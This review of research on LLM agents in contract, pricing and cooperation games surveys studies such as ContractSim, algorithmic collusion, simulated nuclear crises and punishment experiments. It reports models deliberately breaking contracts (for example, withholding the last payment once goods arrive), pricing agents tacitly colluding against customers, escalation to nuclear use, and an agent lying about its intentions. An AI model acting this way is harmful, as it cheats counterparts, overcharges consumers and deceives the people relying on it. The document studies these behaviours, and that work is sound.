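When two parties carry out a contract in stages, each has some power to retaliate. The customer can stop paying and the supplier can stop delivering. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built ContractSim, a simulation of such contracts, and used it to test Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with high reasoning effort.

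In the main setting, a customer with $200 negotiates with a caterer for regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They have up to 50 rounds to agree on prices, deliveries and payments. The contract then runs for 11 weeks, which alternate between payment and production, starting and ending with payment. In four of the six versions of the setting, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients never arrive and others spoil, and only the caterer knows the odds. Once the contract begins, the two sides can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

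The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of these deals left at least one side worse off than no deal. None of the contracts included the optional clauses for late or missing deliveries, such as a deduction from the next payment. When Sajja and Zimmermann warned the negotiators about the risk of default and suggested such clauses, the models added them, but the contracts became hardly more reliable. Without the warning, the models apparently did little to protect themselves against a breach.

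To study how the models carry out contracts, Sajja and Zimmermann gave them 180 prepared contracts instead of the ones they had negotiated. The counterpart was one of three programs. The unconditional complier keeps the contract whatever the other side does, and the exploiter never pays or delivers anything. The conditional complier follows the rule

$$\text{action in week } t = \begin{cases} \text{keep the contract} & \text{if } D_t = 0 \\ \text{pay or deliver nothing} & \text{if } D_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

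where $D_t$ becomes 1 as soon as the program has seen a violation and never returns to 0. This is grim trigger applied to a contract. Its true probability of retaliating is therefore 1, though the model isn't told so. Every prepared contract does contain a clause that entitles either party to stop performing for good after a violation by the other, so the model knows that its counterpart may retaliate.

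The experiment consisted of 4,860 performance games. Multiplying out the conditions gives 3,240 games with a language model in one role and 1,620 baseline games between two programs.

### How often the models broke their contracts

A party defects unilaterally when it violates a contract that its counterpart has kept so far. The table shows the share of games in which the model did this against the conditional complier. In the last row, a second copy of the conditional complier takes the model's place.

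| | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Conditional complier | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The models' ranking on keeping contracts changes with the role, so we can't call any of them the most trustworthy in general. Of the models, Claude broke its contracts least often as a customer and most often as a supplier.

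GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until it had received all the goods, then withheld the last payment. It complied on 83% of its turns, roughly the rate expected if it skipped one of six payments in most games. This is the last-round problem within a single contract, because the supplier has nothing left to withhold after the final delivery.

The customers' payoffs show why waiting was worthwhile. Sajja and Zimmermann measure a customer's payoff as the money it has left plus the value of the food it received. A customer that never paid the conditional complier ended with the $200 it started with. One that kept the contract ended with $343.80 on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $366.10. Against the unconditional complier, which never retaliates, GPT-5.6 Sol made $373.80. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore lost only about a quarter of its gain from breaking contracts to retaliation.

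Suppliers face a different temptation because they receive money before they deliver anything. One of the prepared contracts, for example, schedules $130 of its $180 for the first two payments. Against the conditional complier, a program that took the first payment and delivered nothing averaged a profit of $56.30, compared with $49.00 for a supplier that kept the contract. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that even certain retaliation gave suppliers little reason to deliver, because the payment schedule left the customer with too little to withhold.

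One Claude Opus 5 supplier met its commitments until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped delivering, having explicitly calculated that it would lose less money by forfeiting those payments than by continuing to deliver.

Sajja and Zimmermann used a language model to help classify the reasoning behind the defections, and judged 93.6% of the customers' defections to be deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the suppliers'. They call this analysis preliminary, but the difference makes sense because a customer only has to send the agreed sum, while a supplier can also fail by buying too few ingredients or through bad luck. Difficulty doesn't explain the overall defection rates, however. In the versions with variable conditions, the models remained non-compliant even as a careful supplier's chance of fulfilling the contract rose from about 55% to 95%.

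### When the other side defects first

Against the exploiter, the models usually stopped performing too. When the models were customers, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in every game where it had the opportunity, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99.2% of those games and Claude Opus 5 in 89.5%. As suppliers, all three stopped every time, though not always immediately. Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 before it gave up on a customer that never paid, Gemini 3.6 Flash lost $11.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

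Stopping saves money when the other side has already stopped, so these results don't show whether a wronged agent would retaliate at a cost to itself. They do show that if a model assumes others would respond as it does, it should put $q$ close to 1 for any violation that leaves the other side something to withhold.

Sajja and Zimmermann did not ask the models in ContractSim to estimate $q$, so we can only infer the models' expectations from when they broke their contracts and what they wrote in their reasoning. The timing fits several beliefs. A customer that makes five payments and withholds the sixth may have been certain that the supplier would retaliate if it missed an earlier payment, or may only have thought it likely. It may also have kept paying for a reason unrelated to retaliation. For example, some of the caterers start with only $20 and can't buy enough ingredients without the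 customer's payments.

Comparing the programs doesn't answer the question either. As customers, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol defected against the unconditional complier in 26.1%, 36.7% and 87.2% of games, only slightly less often than against the conditional complier. We should expect the difference to be small, because the two programs behave alike until someone breaks the contract. A better test would be to ask the customer before each payment how likely the supplier is to stop delivering if the money doesn't arrive.

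### Forbidding defection and announcing repeated dealings

In the main experiment, Sajja and Zimmermann told the models only to maximise their own payoff. They then tried adding one instruction at a time. One was to avoid unilateral violations and to plan ahead so that the model wouldn't be forced into one. In another, they told the model that it was in a repeated game, where it might lose future contracts with the same counterpart if it committed a violation.

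These instructions reduced unilateral defection from 16–90% of games to 2.8–13.1%. Telling the models to plan ahead under uncertainty, without mentioning violations, had no significant effect, which is further evidence that poor planning wasn't the main cause of defection.

The announcement of repeated dealings works on the model's expectations, and we can estimate how strong those expectations need to be. Let $T$ be the payoff from breaking a contract that the other side keeps, $R$ the payoff when both keep it and $P$ the payoff when neither does. Sajja and Zimmermann prove that keeping every contract is rational if the weight a party gives to the next contract is at least $(T-R)/(T-P)$, provided that the counterpart is certain to notice a violation and punish it for good. If punishment has only probability $q$, the condition becomes

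$$q \cdot d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2. For GPT-5.6 Sol as a customer, $T$ is about 366, $R$ is about 344 and $P$ is 200, which gives 0.13. If the customer is certain to lose the supplier's business after withholding a payment, a 13% chance of another contract is enough to make paying worthwhile. If $q = 0.6$, the chance needs to be about 22%. These figures are averages over very different contracts, but they suggest that a fairly small chance of repeat business could remove the incentive to skip the last payment.

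Complying with contracts lowered the models' payoffs in the experiment. With the added instructions, the customers' payoffs fell towards those of the conditional complier, and the suppliers' fell well below. Gemini 3.6 Flash still did better than the conditional complier as a customer, but only because it continued to defect. Part of the drop comes from how Sajja and Zimmermann measured payoffs. They told the model about future contracts but ended the game after one, so the scores include what it lost by being honest but none of the later business that honesty was supposed to protect. That doesn't explain why the suppliers did worse than a program that also kept its contracts. Perhaps they bought too many ingredients to make sure they never fell short.

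We also can't tell whether the announcement worked by changing the models' expectations. It mentions violations and their consequences in one sentence, so a model might take it as a hint not to defect. An experimenter could check by telling models different probabilities of another contract and seeing whether they defect less as the probability rises.

### Refusing to sign

A party that foresees a breach can refuse the contract. Sajja and Zimmermann show that this can make compliance rational even in a single contract, if the agent can commit to a plan and its counterpart can tell what the plan is. Unlike retaliation, refusing to sign can also deter a breach at the very end.

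But it only deters breaches that would leave the counterpart worse off than having no deal. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit probably isn't one of them. It gained about $30 per contract at the expense of a supplier that never retaliated, and a supplier whose customer pays in full makes about $49, so a supplier that knew it would lose the last payment would still earn something by signing. It would do better to negotiate a smaller last payment or a higher price, but it would have to predict the breach during the negotiation.

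### Price wars

Expecting retaliation can also sustain behaviour that harms people outside the relationship. Suppose two shops both charge high prices. Either could attract the other's customers by charging less, but the other would probably cut its prices too, and a price war would leave both with lower profits. If each shop expects this, they may cooperate in keeping prices high without any agreement between them, and their customers pay more as a result.

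Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language model agents setting prices in markets with few sellers quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording substantially affected how far prices and profits rose above that level. Fish and colleagues developed methods for analysing the agents' behaviour and identified concern about price wars as one of the causes.

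*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why this result attracted attention. Economists had already seen collusion among programs that learn to set prices by trial and error, but those programs often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from ordinary written instructions.

The agents' concern about a price war is a belief about retaliation, but they don't attach a probability to it. Their sensitivity to wording also suggests that the concern isn't a steady estimate of how the competitor will respond. A phrase in the seller's own instructions contains no information about the competitor, so it shouldn't change what the seller expects the competitor to do.

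### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to measuring the belief itself, because the models had to write down a forecast before every move. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action and stated its confidence. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

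The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models didn't see, from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The table compares the models' forecasts with what their opponents did. A positive bias means opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted.

| Model | Average error, games without a deadline | Overall bias | Average error when it predicted too little aggression |
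|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 179 |

The size of these errors depends on how Payne spaced the numbers, but the errors still allow a rough comparison. In the games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 forecast best and won all six it played against the other two models.

GPT-5.2 lost all four games it played against the other models without a deadline. Its opponents rated it highly credible, but it had credibly shown only restraint. Payne concludes that they escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively, which means their estimate of $q$ was low.

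In games with a deadline, that estimate could be badly wrong. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19. Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a purely conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. A supplier in ContractSim could make a similar mistake by relying on five on-time payments to predict the sixth, because the customer has a different incentive once there is nothing left to deliver.

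Payne argues that the models sometimes recognised a danger and still forecast restraint. His main example is a game in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a strategic strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. The game ended in all-out nuclear war. However, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which the simulation's random accidents turned into a full-scale attack, so Gemini's forecast was fairly close to what GPT-5.2 had decided to do.

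Threats of retaliation rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes, and after 18% of actions at or above the tactical threshold. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played each other, each found the other's threats credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7.

A model that expects its opponent to be hostile has a reason for restraint only if that restraint would make the opponent less hostile. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the counterpart will turn to permanent defection with probability $q$ after a violation, and with probability $r$ even if the agent keeps cooperating. The threat then deters a single violation only if

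$$(q - r) \cdot \frac{d}{1-d} \ge 1$$

With $q = 0.6$ and $d = 0.8$, the left-hand side is 2.4 if $r$ is 0, but 0.8 if $r$ is 0.4. In the second case, the agent expects retaliation just as strongly but still gains by defecting. Payne's forecasts can't distinguish $q$ from $r$, because he asked for one prediction of the opponent's next action, not separate predictions after escalation and after restraint.

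Other features of the design probably made the models more aggressive than they would be in a commercial dispute. Payne gave the leaders personalities, including one with a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios told a model that its opportunity might not come again. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may partly explain the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

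## How agents answer a violation

A buyer that receives substandard parts can withdraw cooperation, for example by holding back its next order. It can pay to punish the supplier, perhaps with a lawsuit that costs more than it could win. It can also warn the supplier about what will happen next time, or forgive it if it makes amends. These responses cost the buyer very different amounts, so a supplier that can expect one of them can't necessarily expect the others.

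### Withdrawing cooperation

A wronged party usually loses nothing by withdrawing cooperation. A player in the prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting against a persistent defector than by cooperating, so it would stop cooperating even if it had no wish to harm the defector. The same is true of the ContractSim agents that stopped performing after their counterpart defaulted.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged a betrayal to see how an agent would react. Two Gemini Pro agents played firms that each chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price for both. Each firm's profit was

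$$\pi_i = 15x_i - x_i(x_1 + x_2)$$

where $x_i$ is its own output. After five rounds, both firms had settled on an output of 3.75, which gave them 28.1 each. The researchers then forced one of them to produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. This raised its profit to 31.6 and cut the other firm's to 21.1. The betrayed agent responded by producing 5.0. When the researchers made the betrayer cut its output to 2.5, giving up profit to the other firm's benefit, the betrayed agent went back to 3.75.

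Yao and colleagues call this retaliation followed by forgiveness. However, each firm also produces 5.0 in this game when neither cooperates, so the agent may simply have stopped cooperating. If it expected the betrayer to produce 5.625 again, its most profitable output was about 4.7. Producing 5.0 instead would have reduced its own profit by 0.1 and the betrayer's by 1.8, so if this was a punishment, the agent gave up very little to inflict it.

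Yao and colleagues describe the agent's motives with a weight $\theta$ on the other firm's profit and a weight $\gamma$ on keeping the two outputs close together. They infer that the betrayal reduced $\theta$ to 0 and raised $\gamma$ to 1. But one choice of output can't determine both weights, because under their formula any pair with $\gamma = 1 + 9\theta$ fits the agent's response equally well.

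The paper shows only one run of this test and doesn't give the betrayed agent's exact instructions. In another game in the paper, the agents' prompt included an instruction to punish anyone who exploited them. If the betrayed agent had similar instructions, its response is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

### Why costly punishment is hard to sustain

Costly punishment can target one member of a group, but someone has to pay for it. In a public goods game with four players who each have 20 tokens, every token in the pot might return 0.4 to each player. A free-rider would then gain 12 tokens by withholding all 20. If each token a punisher spends removes 3 from the free-rider, the punisher must spend 5 to make free-riding unprofitable.

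If punishment would persuade the free-rider to contribute everything in the one remaining round, each of the other players would gain 8 tokens. A player who paid for the punishment would keep only 3 of those 8, while a player who waited would keep all 8 if someone else punished. Waiting is therefore better for any player who thinks the chance that another will punish is above 37.5%. If all three wronged players think so, nobody punishes.

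One remedy is to punish those who fail to punish, but this creates a similar problem because whoever does so must also give something up. A group can instead give the job to a manager. In a negotiation between two parties, the wronged party can't leave the punishment to anyone else, but it also gains from punishing only if the violator's later behaviour will affect it.

### A punishment stage with Qwen 2.5

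In June 2026, Po Han Teo reported a test of costly punishment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played the game above for ten rounds, with and without a punishment stage. In that stage, each agent saw every other agent's contribution and could assign each of them up to 10 points. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the target didn't learn who had assigned it.

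In earlier experiments with people, the punishment stage raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With Qwen models of every size, contributions fell slightly. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received, on average, for each extra token it contributed.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
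|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Three of the six model sizes punished the most generous players hardest. This also happens in some human groups, where punished free-riders retaliate against the contributors they blame. Teo tested for such retaliation by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it dealt in the next. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.12, so being punished hardly predicted punishing others. In the 1.5B and 14B models, the bias against generous players was already strong in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

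Teo concludes that the agents don't retaliate, but the printed prompts suggest that they may not have known they were punished. The agent deciding whom to punish sees only the current round's contributions, not any punishment it has received. The agent deciding how much to contribute isn't told that a punishment stage exists. If these are the complete prompts, an agent could have noticed a punishment only as an unexplained drop in its earnings, so it could hardly have retaliated or contributed more to avoid being punished.

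An agent loses 0.6 overall for each token it contributes, so it gains by contributing only if each extra token averts more than 0.2 points of punishment. Assuming the last column is in points, the 32B agents met this condition. They still contributed no more than before, as we would expect of agents that didn't know about the punishment.

The software also counted any agent's reply it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, so the true amounts were probably higher. Teo thinks this made little difference to the correlations or the figures in the last column. But if the unreadable replies were scattered at random, they would have pulled both towards zero.

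In this experiment, the models punished erratically even when they could see exactly what each agent had contributed. Calling the points a "fee" or a "deduction" instead of a "punishment" had no consistent effect on contributions, though it changed whom the agents targeted.

### Agents that could talk and punish

Larger models from the same period did spend tokens on punishment. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play a very similar game together, also with four players, ten rounds, 20 tokens per round and punishment that removed 3 tokens for each one spent. The agents saw the full history, including who had punished whom. In one condition they could send messages before contributing.

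When the pot grew by a factor of 1.6, talking raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the available tokens, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou say agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

The paper doesn't report how much the agents punished, but we can estimate it from the payoffs. Without messages, agents contributed 48%, which should have given each player about 258 tokens over ten rounds before any punishment. With messages, they contributed 71%, which should have given each about 285. Players actually ended up with about 185 and 127 tokens, less than the 200 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The missing 73 and 158 tokens presumably went on punishing and being punished. Each token spent on punishment destroys 4 in total, so the average player would have spent about 18 tokens on it without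 messages and 39 with them.

This estimate is tentative because some of the published payoffs are hard to explain. When the pot grew by a factor of 4, agents that could talk contributed everything and earned 480 each, which Madmoun and Lahlou describe as optimal, but ten rounds of full contributions should have paid each agent 800. The averages also vary between batches. One set of games without messages averaged 184.4, and another, apparently under the same rules, averaged 211.7.

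The prompt encouraged punishment by asking agents to decide whether it was "a worthwhile strategy to enforce cooperation". Some agents had also read advice that Claude Opus 4.1 had written after earlier games. One DeepSeek agent cited this advice as a reason for punishing a player that had contributed 10 tokens when the others had given 12 to 15. So these models were willing to pay to punish when the instructions presented punishment as a way to enforce cooperation, but they weren't good at judging when it was worth the cost.

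### Assigned punishment strategies

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, went further and told their agents whether to punish. Eight agents, all using Llama 3 70B, ate out in groups of four and split the bill equally. Ordering the expensive meal counted as defection, because the others had to pay for most of it. Each agent's prompt contained one of four strategies:

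- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes defectors.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, then cooperates for good.
- A moralist cooperates and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random. It then adopted the other's strategy with probability

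$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_B - \pi_A)}}$$

where $\pi_A$ is its own payoff and $\pi_B$ is the other agent's. If the other agent had earned 1 more, the probability was 73%, and if it had earned 3 more, 95%.

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten meals each, using two starting mixes of strategies and three ways of setting the cost of punishment. When Llama set the costs, reluctant cooperators came to dominate whichever mix the simulation started with. When punishment cost the target three or six times as much as the punisher, cooperator-punishers and moralists came to dominate instead. Once nobody defected, those two strategies earned the same, so which became more common depended on chance.

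The agents followed their assigned strategies without error, so Llama 3 can punish when instructed to, but this doesn't show that it would choose to punish without an instruction. A formula decided which strategies the agents copied, so the spread of punishing strategies isn't evidence that the model prefers them. The only hint of the model's own tendencies comes from the two runs in which it set the costs, where the penalties were apparently too weak to deter defection.

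A company can still use this result by instructing its agent to punish violations. Its counterparts should then expect the agent to follow the instruction, whatever the underlying model tends to do without it, but they would first have to find out what the instruction says.

### Forgiving after amends

Forgiveness is a risk because the violator may defect again. In CoopEval's game, suppose the violator will return to cooperation with probability $r$ if the wronged player gives it another chance, and that otherwise both will defect from then on. Cooperating again costs the wronged player 1 in the current round. If the violator does return, the wronged player gains 1 in every later round, so forgiving is worthwhile if

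$$r \cdot \frac{d}{1-d} \ge 1$$

where $d$ is the chance of another round. With $d = 0.8$, $r$ needs to be at least 0.25. An apology is useful if it helps the wronged player estimate $r$, but anyone can apologise for free. Compensation costs something, so it may be better evidence that the violator wants to restore the relationship.

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested both with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone, and offered each the chance to apologise. The agents then saw each other's messages and made one more move.

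The payoffs in this experiment were penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the standard version, each agent got 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other agent got 10. Two other versions changed the penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

In one part of the study, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its victim's penalty. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent was told that it alone had defected. All four models apologised in every one of these trials.

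| Model | Trials with compensation | Average points transferred | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no trials |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation helps. Its apologising agents always cooperated on the next move, so only the victims' behaviour differed. Victims cooperated every time they received compensation, but defected in 18 of the 22 trials when they received only an apology. A transfer of 5 points splits the original penalty of 10 evenly, which may have seemed fair to the victim.

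Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that this is only an association, because the agents chose whether to compensate. Agents that paid may have written more convincing messages, or paid more often under one set of penalties. The researchers could rule out both explanations by assigning the transfers at random and keeping the messages the same.

Compensation didn't have the same effect with the other models. Mistral's apologising agents cooperated in 18 of 30 trials, but their victims cooperated only once. Many Claude agents that gave compensation then defected again. Some seem to have confused the two options. In one trial, Claude transferred 2 points and proposed that both sides choose option A from then on, apparently unaware that A meant defecting, and both sides then chose it.

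When compensation wasn't available, Claude's victims cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting alone, which left too few defections without an apology to compare. GPT-5.5's victims cooperated after 66% of its apologies, Gemini's after 46% and Mistral's after only 21%.

Forgiving a violator that compensates the other agent doesn't have to encourage violations. In the standard version, defecting alone saves an agent 2 points compared with mutual cooperation. The average transfer was larger than that for every model, so an agent that defected and then transferred the average amount would have been better off cooperating. In the version where mutual cooperation carries a penalty of 5, the compensation would have to exceed 5 to have the same effect.

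### What makes a threat credible

A warning is easiest to believe when carrying out the threat would benefit the wronged party. In one of Ufeoshi and colleagues' trials, a Gemini victim wrote, "If you keep choosing OptionA, I will have to switch to OptionA". In the standard version, switching would reduce the victim's penalty from 10 to 6 if the other agent kept defecting, so that agent had good reason to believe the warning. Both cooperated on the next move, but one exchange can't show that the warning was the cause.

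A threat to punish is harder to believe when carrying it out would cost the threatener money. It becomes more believable if the threatener expects to deal with the violator again, has punished others before, or has committed itself to punishing in a way it can't easily reverse. In Yao and colleagues' model of the Gemini agents, the motive to punish drops to zero in the final round, when there are no further dealings to protect.

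A threat also deters only if holding back would prevent the harm, as in Payne's nuclear crises. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested two kinds of threat in a simulation where four agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. When all four GPT-4.1-mini agents cooperated, each took 10 units per round and the stock survived. The researchers then gave one agent a plan for uncooperative behaviour and left the other three unchanged.

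In one sample plan, the agent warns the others that if anyone takes more than 8 units, it will take 40 units in every later round. It keeps to the limit until another agent takes 15, then carries out the threat and announces that it won't forgive. In another plan, the agent demands 25 units per round for itself, takes that much from the start, and threatens to empty the fishery if anyone objects.

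The agent's demand reduced a score that combines the survival of the stock, the size of the catch, equality and overfishing from 100% to 20%. The demand left little for the others. If they had kept taking 10 units each, the total catch would have risen from 40 units per round to 55.

Threatening to punish violations did less damage. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call it the most stable of the six uncooperative behaviours they tested, because the agent takes more only after a violation. But in the same passage they say the stock lasted longest with an agent that lied about its intentions. They didn't compare the punishing agent with one that kept to the limit without making threats, so we can't tell whether the threat prevented overfishing.

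Carrying out this threat would be disastrous for the group, including the two innocent agents, because the punisher alone would catch 40 units, as much as all four agents took together when they cooperated. The punisher would gain from this large catch until the stock ran out, which makes the threat more believable but might lead the others to suspect that it wanted an excuse to overfish. The punishment is also permanent, so once it begins, the violator has no reason to return to the limit.

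### What a counterpart should expect

In most of this evidence, agents readily stop cooperating with a defector when that protects their own payoff, but whether they will give up some of their own payoff to punish the defector depends heavily on the model and its instructions. The evidence on such punishment comes entirely from models released in 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The recent studies of Claude, GPT and Gemini models mostly tested whether agents stopped cooperating.

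An agent considering a violation should therefore estimate the probability of each response separately. A supplier can be fairly confident that a cheated buyer will withhold any payment it still owes. The supplier has much less reason to expect the buyer to spend money punishing it after the last payment, unless it knows the buyer has instructions to do so.

The estimate should also depend on which model the counterpart uses. In the part of Ufeoshi and colleagues' study that allowed compensation, victims defected on the next move in 59 of 60 trials for Mistral, 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5. We can compare these rates with the rate needed to deter a violation in the standard version. Suppose an agent defects once, makes no amends and then cooperates again. It saves 2 points, but loses 8 if the victim defects once in return. With an 80% chance of another round, the agent gains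 nothing on average from the violation if the victim defects at least 31% of the time.

Mistral, Gemini and Claude were all above that threshold. GPT-5.5 was far below it, but its victims had nearly always been offered compensation. When compensation wasn't available, they defected after about 34% of apologies, just above the threshold. An agent that sees GPT-5.5 forgive a violator that paid compensation would therefore be wrong to conclude that it could cheat GPT-5.5 without paying. These rates come from pairs of identical models, and a victim may respond differently to an unfamiliar counterpart.

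None of these experiments measured whether agents anticipate such differences. Teo asked the Qwen agents how much they expected the others to contribute, but not how much punishment they expected. Ufeoshi and colleagues recorded how victims responded, but didn't ask the violators to predict this. Payne's forecasts come closer to measuring anticipation, but they can't isolate the retaliation a model expected either.

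Researchers could use the public goods game to measure the link between expecting retaliation and contributing. They would tell the agents about the punishment stage and, before each contribution, ask how many punishment points they would expect for contributing 0, 10 or 20 tokens. Comparing the answers with the punishment agents actually receive would show how accurate their expectations are. Researchers could also give only some agents an accurate record of past punishments and compare the two groups' contributions to see whether expecting retaliation changes what agents do.

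## Contracts, mediators and managers in place of retaliation

A contract can deter a violation even if the wronged party would never retaliate. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2 points, and a third party collects the payment. The contract lowers the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises the lone cooperator's from 0 to 2.

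| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns the agent 2 and defecting earns it 1, whatever the counterpart does. The agent no longer has to estimate how likely the counterpart is to punish it, but it does have to trust the third party. Let $t$ be the penalty, $e$ the probability that the third party charges a lone defector, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly charges a cooperator. Cooperation is the best response to either action if

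$$(e - f)\,t > 1$$

For the contract to work with a penalty of 2, the third party has to be at least 50 percentage points more likely to charge a defector than a cooperator. This condition doesn't depend on how long the relationship will last, so the contract works in the last round too.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It announces a plan, and each player then either delegates its move to the mediator or chooses for itself. Under one such plan, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the counterpart delegates, the agent gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If the counterpart chooses for itself, the mediator defects for the agent, which is the agent's best move. The agent is therefore never worse off by delegating.

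The agent still has to read the plan carefully. In one of the sample prompts from Tewolde and colleagues, the mediator cooperates even for a player who delegates alone, so an agent can defect against a delegating counterpart and get 3 instead of 2.

### Four mechanisms compared

CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, compares contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points.

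Two of the four games are the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game described earlier. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. A seller who undercuts a price of 5 by 1 earns 6, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and its partner decides whether to share the returns. If the investor pays and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the investor pays and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

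With repetition, agents met the same counterparts in every round. With reputation, they met new ones each round and saw a record of what each had done. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted for the proposals they approved of. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

The average payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after a simulated process that favours models with higher payoffs.

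| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not run |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not run |
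| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the score was 0.07 because the models almost always defected, as described at the start. Earlier studies had attributed this kind of selfishness to reasoning models, but Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning also defected.

Contracts had the best average, but their lead over repetition came from two games. The difference was largest in the public goods game, where a contract can charge only the free-rider. Contracts and repetition were close in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game.

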